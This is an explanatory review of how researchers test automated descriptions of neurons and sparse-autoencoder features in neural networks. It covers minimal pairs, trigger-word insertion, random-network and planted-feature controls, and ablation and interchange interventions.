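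Raters also got about 13% of labels wrong. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, that error rate produces about 130 images wrongly labeled as lizards for every image that shows one. Combining several ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number needed by another factor of about five. In the resulting comparison, Linear Explanations, a method that looks for the concepts that best predict a neuron's activations, produced the best descriptions. Raters judged a version limited to one concept per neuron, and it scored higher than descriptions written by language models.

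Even these broader tests can pass a description that names the wrong trigger. For the imaginary *court* unit and its 1,000 passages, the description *legal text* would have a purity of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Its clarity would probably be high too, because a language model asked to write legal passages will put *court* in most of them. Text written by a model has much the same correlations as text written by people. To separate the word *court* from the legal topic, someone has to change one and keep the other.

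### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one respect. Huang and colleagues made such pairs for a neuron described as *small or minor changes, issues or improvements*. In one pair, winning the lottery was "a minor turning point" in the first sentence and a major one in the second. Other pairs used opposites such as *tiny* and *enormous* or *mild* and *intense*.

The neuron activated about as strongly on the large and important things as on the small ones, so smallness is not what triggers it, even if the explainer's examples were all about small things. It might instead respond to adjectives of size or importance in general. Testing that would require new pairs, for instance with *minor* replaced by *recent*.

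In a manual check of 100 descriptions that left out some of what activated the neuron, at least six missed an opposite. For example, a neuron described in terms of *below* was also active on *above*. Most of the other omissions had no clear connection with the description but formed coherent groups of their own.

Another neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was also active on *Google* and *Facebook* when they followed the word *on*. The days that failed to activate it had no *on* before them, which suggests that the preposition is part of the trigger. Changing "on Wednesday" to "every Wednesday" in otherwise identical sentences would test this directly.

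What a pair of inputs can show depends on what it keeps fixed. If a unit's trigger is smallness, replacing *minor* with *major*, which changes the meaning but keeps the grammar, should lower its activation. Replacing *minor* with *slight* should not, because this changes the word but keeps the meaning. For the *court* unit, the relevant edit is the second kind, such as replacing *court* with *tribunal*. In some newer systems for image networks, the explainer can edit inputs itself while it develops a description.

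### Trigger words in unrelated text

A complementary test is to add the suspected trigger to a text that lacks it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with SAE features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by looking for ones more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, so the description *reasoning* rests on a correlation, whether a person or a language model supplies it. Step-by-step solutions also contain more words such as *wait* and *let*, and a feature might be responding to those words instead.

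For each model and layer, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from general web text. They found the words on which each feature was most active, then inserted a few of them into web text, typically three words in a passage of 64 tokens. They compared 500 passages with the insertions and 500 without, using Cohen's $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{inserted}} - \bar a_{\text{original}}}{s}$$

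where $\bar a$ is the average activation and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. The 14 main experiments covered two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. In these, 45–90% of the features showed at least a small increase ($d \geq 0.2$), and 23–66% showed a large one ($d \geq 0.8$).

In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost as high as on real reasoning text (558). The medians were further apart, at 26 for the original text, 69 with the insertions and 144 for reasoning text. The close match in the averages may therefore be largely due to a few very active features.

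The effect also varied between models. In two older Gemma 2 models, no more than 8% of features showed a large increase, and around half showed a negligible one. The standard was lenient, because Ma and colleagues tried eight ways of inserting words and counted each feature's strongest response.

Even a large increase does not fully show that a feature responds to the inserted word rather than to reasoning. A word like *therefore* is evidence that someone is reasoning, so a feature that tracked reasoning might well become more active when the word appears. The second half of the study is more informative on this question because it covers 248 features on which inserted words had little effect.

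For each of these 248 features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a hypothesis about the trigger and then had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples by writing two kinds of text. The first kind fit the hypothesis but was meant to contain no reasoning. It counted as a counterexample if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second kind paraphrased the feature's top reasoning examples and counted if the activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini classified none of the features as genuine reasoning features.

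One feature in Gemma 3 4B was strongly active on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about Jane, who has seven stickers and gives four away. It was inactive on a paraphrase that did the same subtraction in an impersonal style. But it was strongly active on a text that began "To support the developers effectively, I first comprehensively stocked the break room". Its trigger seems to be a style of first-person narration, with words like *first*, *next* and *effectively*.

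The paraphrases are stronger evidence than the supposedly non-reasoning texts. Some of those texts are plans, such as how to pack fragile china, and a plan arguably involves reasoning. If a feature is inactive when the same calculation appears in other words, its description is harder to defend.

However, Gemini was used to search for failures and could make repeated attempts. The results show that *reasoning* is not the exact trigger of these features, but not how often the description would mislead someone on ordinary text. They also do not rule out that the model being studied represents reasoning across many features at once, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

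They also offer a mathematical reason why SAE features might favour such cues. Suppose the model's activity on reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is a direction for a recurring cue such as *wait*, and $g$ is random variation spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The variation stands for all the different forms that reasoning can take. Let $\lambda$ be the weight of the SAE's penalty on feature activity. In an idealised SAE whose features already point in the right directions, the cue keeps a size of $a - \lambda/2$ (or zero, if that is negative). The share of the variation that survives, measured by its expected squared size, is at most

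$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

If $a = b$ and $\lambda = 0.4b$, the cue keeps 80% of its size. At most 48% of the variation remains when it is spread over 25 directions, and at most 5% when it is spread over 100. The penalty removes many small contributions but only shrinks a single large one. This model leaves out how an SAE learns its directions, so it shows a possible cause of the experimental results, not necessarily the actual one.

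### One trigger or several

Edited inputs can also help when a unit seems to have several unrelated triggers. A standard example of this, known as polysemanticity, is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

Cammarata, who worked on the early studies of InceptionV1, now says the standard examples from vision were errors. In Cammarata's view, neurons seldom combine arbitrary concepts but start with one trigger and extend to neighbouring ones during training. For instance, one neuron in a language model first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and finally *do it yourself*. The last phrase does not contain *iy*, so someone who knew only the first and last triggers would think them unrelated.

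Much of the evidence from vision comes from retrained networks. In an InceptionV1-style network with more recent architectural improvements, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. That result does not establish what the original cat-and-car neuron was detecting.

Edited images could help show whether the neuron responds to a visual property that cat faces and car fronts share, such as a shape, or has two separate triggers. If it responds to a shared shape, an image of that shape alone should activate it, and distorting the shape should lower the activation even if the cat is still recognisable. If it has two separate triggers, these predictions need not hold. Top-activating photographs cannot settle the question, because every photograph of a cat's face contains both the cat and the shape.

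Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The estimate depends on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise say that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If this is right, many of the descriptions from 2023 were poor because the methods were weak, and better methods could identify the trigger correctly.

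Imperfect descriptions can already be useful on new text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for detecting harmful text based on the neurons' automated descriptions, top-activating passages and contributions to the output. These neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

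All the tests on inputs measure only the unit's activation, so they provide no evidence about its effect. Sometimes the effect helps explain the trigger. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations looked unrelated to ships, but Cammarata found that it was often active just before the word *boat*. The tool used to assess the context had used only the preceding text.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give a clearer case from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron contributes the word *John* to the output on two prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which covers only when it is active, does not mention John. A researcher could edit prompts until the list of triggers was complete and still find no connection between passwords and the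 Gospels, because the two prompts share only the word that comes next.

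## Controls with a known answer: random networks, toy models and planted functions

Nobody knows the correct description of a neuron in Llama 3.1, or whether a short one exists. Researchers can instead test a description method on a system where they already know the answer. In a negative control, there is nothing learned to find, for example because the network's weights are random. If the method still produces convincing results, those results do not depend on what a network has learned. In a positive control, researchers build a known answer into the system and check whether the method recovers it.

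### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and was then scored on the fuzzing test. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked example above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

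| Version of the model | What is random | Fuzzing scores | Range of tokens that activate a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Well above chance | Wider in later layers |
| Before training | All weights | Similar to trained | Narrow in all layers |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the trained model's averages and variances | Similar to trained | Narrow in all layers |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | All weights except those that convert tokens to vectors and back | Similar to trained | Narrow in all layers |
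| Noise control | The input vector, drawn afresh each time a token occurs | About chance | Wide in all layers |

In Pythia-6.9B, 16 example features from the trained model score between 0.63 and 0.99, while five from the early layers of the noise control score between 0.46 and 0.57. In Heap and colleagues' plots, the curves for the random models lie much closer to the trained model's curves than to the control's.

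One feature from a random network is described as "Adjectives describing size, or nouns representing concepts or objects", followed by another clause about size. The active word in all three of its top examples is *small*. Another feature, in layer 20 of a network with entirely random weights, is described as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something, but its top examples are *Starkville*, *Stark Raving Solutions* and *Tony Stark*.

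Descriptions of trained models can go wrong in the same way. A feature in the first layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B scored 0.96 with a description about words that start with *Re* and often indicate repetition or return. The five examples printed for it contain names such as *Kreber* and *Kreiger*, which do not start with *Re*.

### How text alone can produce describable features

A random network still gives each token a fixed vector, and the residual stream carries that vector forward through the layers. Each position holds one of about 50,000 possible tokens, so most tokens are rare. An SAE picks out patterns that occur rarely but always have the same direction, so it can find tokens even if the network has learned nothing about them. The noise control removes this regularity by giving a token a different vector each time it appears, and the scores then drop to chance.

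Heap and colleagues add a mathematical argument. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few active elements out of many:

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is a list of activations that are mostly near zero, the columns of $D$ are the elements' directions, and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

A linear layer keeps the same few elements active and changes only their directions. Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed word vectors through small random networks with a ReLU. The outputs were easier to express as sums of a few features than the inputs were. Random networks may create some of this sparse structure as well as preserve it, and the experiments do not show which matters more.

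Some of the descriptions may still be true. The feature for *small* does activate on that word, and replacing the word would probably deactivate it, so the description *the word "small"* could be right about the trigger. But the network has learned nothing about size, so there is no reason to expect that switching the feature off would affect the output in any way related to size. Much larger random transformers should give similar results, because they also give each token a fixed vector, but running the control on them takes a lot of compute because it requires new SAEs. For Pythia-6.9B, it took about 70 hours on one A100 GPU for each version of the model.

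### Where trained models differ

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Their claim concerns average scores, and they found a simple measure that does separate the two cases. For each feature, let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation, across its top-activating examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the feature is active on only one token and grows as the activation spreads over more of them. In trained models it rises from layer to layer, whereas in random models it stays low.

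Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high description score. High entropy alone is not enough to show learning, since the noise control's features also have high entropy but are meaningless. In the random models, descriptions generally did worse as a feature's activity spread over more tokens. Researchers seeking evidence of learning should therefore look for descriptions that succeed on features active on many different tokens.

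Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, apply the same idea to positions in the text. They measure how much each position influences a feature's activation, convert these influences into shares and compute the entropy. The entropy is low for a feature that depends only on the current word and high for one that depends on many parts of the passage. Context-dependent reasoning features had higher entropy than token-driven features in 73–84% of the pairs compared.

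Lin and colleagues then examined SAE features that other work uses to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training). Most of the effective features scored low on the new measure and responded to position in the text rather than to harmful intent. Their useful effect did not reveal what activated them. Lin and colleagues call their measure correlational, and even a high value does not show that the model uses a feature.

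### Random parts inside the SAE

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One version used fixed random decoder directions. Another used fixed random encoder directions, so training could adjust only the threshold for each feature's activity. In a less strict version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

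On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of features from the softer version were right for about 88% of test excerpts, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. The two also scored about the same on an interchange test, with 0.73 for the softer version and 0.72 for the ordinary SAE. In this test, researchers transfer some feature activations from one city to another, for example from *Tokyo* to *Paris*, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

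The softer version is only partly random, though, because its directions can still learn a lot in training. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder was also free to learn. With fully fixed decoder directions, the interchange score fell to 0.57–0.62, and with a fixed encoder, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7.

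The fixed versions still did better than one might expect from random parts. In the interchange test, they did so partly because a trained mask selects which features to transfer. The test therefore shows that some combination of features can change the country without changing the language, but this is weak evidence about any single feature.

### Descriptions as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the many tests it ran. The paper argues that interpretability has a related but deeper problem. It describes an explanation as an estimate from limited data, which researchers should compare with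 explicit alternatives.

The simplest alternative is that the same method would do equally well on a random network. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained model, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the scores after repeating the whole analysis on $B$ random versions. Then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \geq T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

For descriptions, $T$ could be the average fuzzing score. A small $p$ means that random networks seldom score as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

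In the paper's own experiments, probes for sentiment in film reviews did better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the token vectors and survives random processing. The difference between the trained and random scores estimates what the trained layers add.

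Randomising a single block tests whether a result depends on that block. Randomly rotating a layer's activity tests whether the individual neurons matter or only the space they span. Some of these checks require no retraining, which makes them practical for large models. Researchers also use random directions as controls when they test steering.

Interventions do not remove the problem. The paper cites work in which researchers searched random networks and found *circuits* (groups of connected units that supposedly carry out a task). In other work, researchers used interchange interventions to match random networks to proposed algorithms. If a method allows a great many possible explanations, one may pass the test even though training has produced nothing to explain.

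Even when a network does compute something, several explanations of it may pass the tests. Suppose units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who ablates $B$ finds that $A$ is enough to produce the right output, and one who ablates $A$ finds the same for $B$. They could publish incompatible accounts, each fully supported by its own experiment. Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 changes the output to 1, which refutes the account in which only $B$ matters. Setting $B$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 refutes the other account.

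In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates. The paper also calls a comparison with random networks a low bar, and exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to generate hypotheses. Descriptions qualify for that exemption as long as researchers treat them as hypotheses.

### Planted features

Random networks can show that a score is too easy to achieve, but to test whether a method gets the right answer, researchers need a system where they already know it. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 planted features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on this activity and gave each one the correct number of features.

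When all planted features were equally common, three of the four types accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activity but recovered almost none of the features, with one finding 3 of the 3,200. The fourth was a TopK SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. It recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%. In that case, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, and nearly all the features they found were common.

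A description of an SAE feature can be accurate even if the feature matches nothing the model uses. Recovering features may be harder in the artificial data than in a real model because active features interfere with each other more. In 100 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 19 other active features produce interference of about $0.1\sqrt{19} \approx 0.44$ times a feature's own size. In 2,304 dimensions, 160 active features would produce only about 0.26. However, real features are correlated with each other, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about large models, but they do show that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

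### Matching directions that have no effect

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) added interventions to a smaller version of this test. A toy network compressed 32 planted features into 8 dimensions and learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network's activity and paired each planted feature with the SAE feature whose decoder direction was closest, counting the pair as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

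Bal then ablated each matched SAE feature while only its planted feature was present, and measured

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{average drop in the target output}}{\text{average absolute change in the other outputs}}$$

For steering, the numerator is the average rise in the target output when the planted feature is absent and the SAE feature is forced on. A ratio near 1 means the target changes no more than everything else. Bal compared a good SAE (4 active features per input) with a poor one (13), and later repeated the analysis with newly trained SAEs.

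| SAE | Matched feature never active | Median specificity, ablation | Median specificity, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, first run | 2 of 22 | 168.8 | 149.9 |
| Poor, first run | 17 of 22 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Good, second run | 2 of 22 | 133.8 | 37.7 |
| Poor, second run | 3 of 18 | 68.3 | 16.9 |

The first run includes the closest match for every planted feature, however poor, while the second includes only successful matches. The second run therefore gives the better estimate of how many successfully matched features in the poor SAE have no causal effect, at 3 of 18, or 17%. Bal's headline figure of up to 77% comes from the first run's 17 of 22, but only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90.

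Some of the features with no effect under ablation had nearly perfect matches. In the second run, planted features 1 and 8 pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, and the good SAE used one feature for both. That SAE feature was active whenever planted feature 1 was present. Planted feature 8 pushed it below zero, and the ReLU then set it to zero, so it was useless for detecting planted feature 8 and ablating it had no effect on the output for 8. Forcing it to a negative value was still a very effective way to steer that output, raising it with a specificity of 310.

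This case depends on Bal ignoring the sign of the cosine when counting matches. A signed comparison would have shown −0.9997, an obvious warning. The steering test also gave the SAE feature a negative value, which it never has in normal operation. Opposite pairs like this account for every inactive match in the second run. In the first run, most of the poor SAE's inactive features were inactive because other features consistently took the 13 available places.

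Bal did not test written descriptions, but the experiment shows that evidence about an SAE feature's decoder direction is not enough to establish when the feature is active, even in a network this simple.

A first attempt on GPT-2 small gives little idea of how common the problem is in real models. Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from example prompts and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and the feature matched to one of them was never active when that concept was present. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34. One SAE feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that many of the matches were poor to begin with.

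### Functions with a known rule

None of these positive controls tests the explainer. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) does, using more than 2,000 functions built with known rules. Some transform numbers or strings of letters. Some imitate neurons that respond to one concept, such as *road transport*, or to either of two concepts. Others map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital, sometimes with an exception for one region.

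To imitate a neuron, the researchers prompted the language model Vicuna-13B to judge whether a word was associated with a given concept, and used its probability of answering yes as the activation. The activation averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words, so the imitation neuron followed a known rule, though imperfectly.

In one condition, the explainer received ten examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated. In another, it chose its own inputs and saw the results. In a third, it started from the examples and then ran experiments. A second language model read the explainer's description and picked which of three examples fitted it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

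| Explainer | Evidence | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Own experiments | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Examples | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | Both | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | Own experiments | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 | Examples | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | Both | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Experiments could be very informative once the explainer had found roughly the right topic. For *road transport*, GPT-4 found that *car* gave a high value, then tried *airplane*, *bus*, *boat* and *helicopter*, and correctly limited its description to ground vehicles. But the models tended to begin with simple words such as *apple* and *dog*, which don't help identify a function for arachnids or *The New York Times*. Examples helped them find the right topic. Further experiments raised GPT-4's score for relations from 0.74 to 0.92 but did not improve its score for concepts.

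Choosing among three options is also a lenient test. A description such as *vehicles* would usually be enough to pick *bus* over two unrelated words, even if the function excludes boats. On string functions, GPT-4 passed 82% of these tests but wrote code that reproduced the function exactly only 23% of the time.

The success rates are out of date, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. The design is still useful for testing whether an explainer finds a simple rule when one exists. But a real unit may have no such rule, and FIND's concept functions cannot test claims about effects because they have no later layers to influence.

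## Interventions on neurons: swapping, removing and replacing their activity

Several years before language models wrote descriptions of neurons, researchers were removing neurons from image networks to see what those neurons did. The dispute that followed was about which output to measure, a problem that also affects tests of descriptions.

### Selective neurons in image networks

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as *bedroom* or *waterfall*. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether a network depends most on the neurons that respond mainly to one class. They measured each neuron's class selectivity as

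$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average on all the others. The index is 0 for a neuron that treats all classes alike and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one. They then set each neuron's activation to zero and recorded how much the network's test loss (a measure of its errors) increased. In convolutional networks they removed a whole channel at a time, meaning the output of one filter at every position in the image.

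A neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage removing it would do. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for small photographs it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying networks through their most selective neurons could be misleading. They had measured selectivity only for whole classes, however, and noted that the result might not hold for neurons selective for simpler features.

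Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got the same result for overall accuracy but also looked at each class separately. One neuron in AlexNet, an early image network, responded to beds. Removing it lowered accuracy over 365 kinds of place from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Such losses barely change overall accuracy, because a drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

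Other neurons followed the same pattern. Removing a neuron for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the *waterfall* class by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and removing more selective neurons generally caused larger drops. Chance always somewhat inflates the largest of 365 drops. However, in the examples, the classes with the largest drops also matched the images that most activated the neuron, which chance would not produce.

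The two studies are therefore compatible. A description such as *beds* suggests which outputs to check, and a test of overall accuracy can neither confirm nor refute it. But a description of what activates a neuron is still not a description of the neuron's effect. One neuron responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it did the most damage to *ambulance*, *tow truck* and *pop bottle*. All three may carry lettering, but few people would have predicted that list from the description.

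Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticised work on single neurons more broadly. They argued that researchers often assume, without testing it, that a neuron is responsible for some clearly defined part of a network's behaviour. One of their examples is the well-known "sentiment neuron", a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

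Removing one neuron can understate its role, because other neurons may carry the same information. It also cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing class selectivity during training. The networks still performed largely as well, and some improved. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters in the first stages of training.

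These training experiments don't show whether a trained network depends on the neuron being described. A network that has a neuron for beds can depend on it to recognise bedrooms, even if another network might learn to recognise them without one.

Leavitt and Morcos recommended stating a prediction that could fail. If neurons selective for curves matter individually, removing them should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, and the most selective neurons should cause the largest drop. If the network instead relies on directions spread over many neurons, removing such a direction should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron. Few tests of written descriptions have made predictions this specific.

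### Swapping activations between prompts

Huang and colleagues' second test of GPT-4's descriptions comes close to that standard. It checks the mediator claim with interchange interventions on GPT-2 XL. For neurons described as *years*, the full test would go as follows:

1. Choose a template whose correct continuation depends on the concept, such as "The year after Y is".
2. Choose words for Y, and check that the model completes the template correctly for every one of them.
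3. Swap the neurons' activations from a source prompt (Y = 2000) into a base prompt (Y = 2023).
4. Count a success if the model now answers 2001, and a failure if it answers anything else.

In the actual experiments, Huang and colleagues used at least 30 words for each template and paired them at random to make 256 pairs of base and source prompts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of successes:

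$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\big[\,Y_{b_i}(do(A = A(s_i))) = Y_{s_i}\,\big]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source prompts in pair $i$, $A$ stands for the activations of all the swapped neurons, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

The year template is only an example of the method. The experiments covered six concepts with two tasks each, and about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions mention one of these concepts.

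| Concept | Share of all descriptions | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | Convert miles to kilometres; compare two years |
| Verbs | 9% | Choose the tense; continue a pattern of verbs with and without objects |
| Locations | 4% | Name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
| Names of people | 1% | Choose *he* or *she*; name a politician's office |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Choose the tense; name the next day |
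| Plurals | 0.1% | Choose the verb form; choose the pronoun |

Swapping the activity of a single neuron never changed the answer, so Huang and colleagues swapped groups, from 1% of the neurons up to all of them. They swapped activity at the concept word in the first 24 layers, and at the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word, in later layers.

They chose some groups by description, taking the neurons whose descriptions matched the concept with the highest scores, and others at random. They chose a third kind by activity, taking neurons that were strongly active on the concept words in the test sentences and only weakly active on the other words.

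On most tasks, editing the neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions worked about as well as editing random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their measured activity.

The successful baseline is also correlational. Huang and colleagues ranked the neurons using only their activity on ordinary sentences, without any interventions, so the experiment does not show that correlation is useless for finding neurons that matter. The descriptions failed because they lost information at several points. GPT-4 was given only a few top excerpts and had to compress them into a phrase, which often fitted other text poorly. The baseline used the activations directly, on the same sentences in which the swaps took place.

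The test may be unfair to some correct descriptions. The two prompts in a pair contain different examples of the same concept, such as two numbers. A neuron that detected numbers perfectly might have the same activation on both, so swapping its activation between them would change nothing. The description *numbers* would still correctly state what activates the neuron, and the neuron could still help the model treat the word as a number. Detecting that role would require swapping activations between a number and another kind of word.

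This objection weakens the case against individual descriptions, but it doesn't explain the gap between the methods. Neurons that were active on the concept words did transfer the answer when enough of them were swapped together. If the descriptions had correctly picked out those neurons, choosing neurons by their descriptions should have worked about as well.

The baseline succeeded, but it was far from precise. In the first layer, 20% of the neurons (1,280 of the 6,400 in each layer of GPT-2 XL) accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Swapping this many at the position of a number also replaces much of what the layer adds for that word, so part of the effect may come from the word's identity rather than a general concept. In the middle and later layers, swaps had an effect only when Huang and colleagues combined several consecutive layers.

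They concluded that single neurons are probably not the best unit for studying causal effects. More recent work has found much smaller groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as *are* after "The parents" and *is* after "The parent". They estimated each neuron's influence on that choice from gradients, using 300 pairs of sentences. Then they kept the most influential neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and tested the model on 40 new pairs. They measured

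$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb form. The gap is $m(M)$ for the intact model, $m(C)$ when only the chosen neurons work normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ when none do.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing just those neurons eliminated almost all of the model's preference for the right form. These results differ from Huang and colleagues' partly because the model and task are different, but the method of selecting neurons probably matters more, because gradients, unlike a record of activity, take account of the weights leading out of a neuron.

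A neuron can also have a clear role without determining an answer by itself. Shone and Dunlap switched off neurons in language models and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So if swapping one neuron's activity doesn't change the answer, that is only weak evidence against a description of the neuron, unless the description implies that the neuron determines the answer by itself.

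### Replacing real activations with predicted ones

OpenAI's 2023 study included a different intervention, called ablation scoring, which Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* calls the gold standard for scoring a description. The researchers put the simulated activations into the network in place of the real ones and compare the network's output with its normal output. The score is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_x D\big(f_{\text{sim}}(x),\, f(x)\big)}{\sum_x D\big(f_{\text{mean}}(x),\, f(x)\big)}$$

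where $f(x)$ is the normal output on input $x$, $f_{\text{sim}}(x)$ the output with the predicted activations, and $f_{\text{mean}}(x)$ the output when the neuron always has its average activation. $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are. OpenAI used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. Perfect predictions give a score of 1, and predictions no better than the constant average give 0.

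On randomly chosen text, most of OpenAI's descriptions scored very close to 0. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found similar results for image networks. They used the change in the network's loss as $D$ and used SigLIP to estimate how likely each image was to contain the described concept.

They also proposed a richer form of description, the linear explanation, which is a weighted sum of up to ten concepts:

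$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$, and the weights $w_i$ are fitted to the full range of the neuron's activations. One neuron in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dogs and similar animals, but descriptions from older methods included only the snow.

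For comparison they scored three of those older methods. Network Dissection matches neurons to labelled regions of images, MILAN is the method of Hernandez and colleagues, and CLIP-Dissect compares the top 100 images with a list of words. These are the averages for the last group of layers in ResNet-50:

| Method | Correlation with real activations | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
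| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
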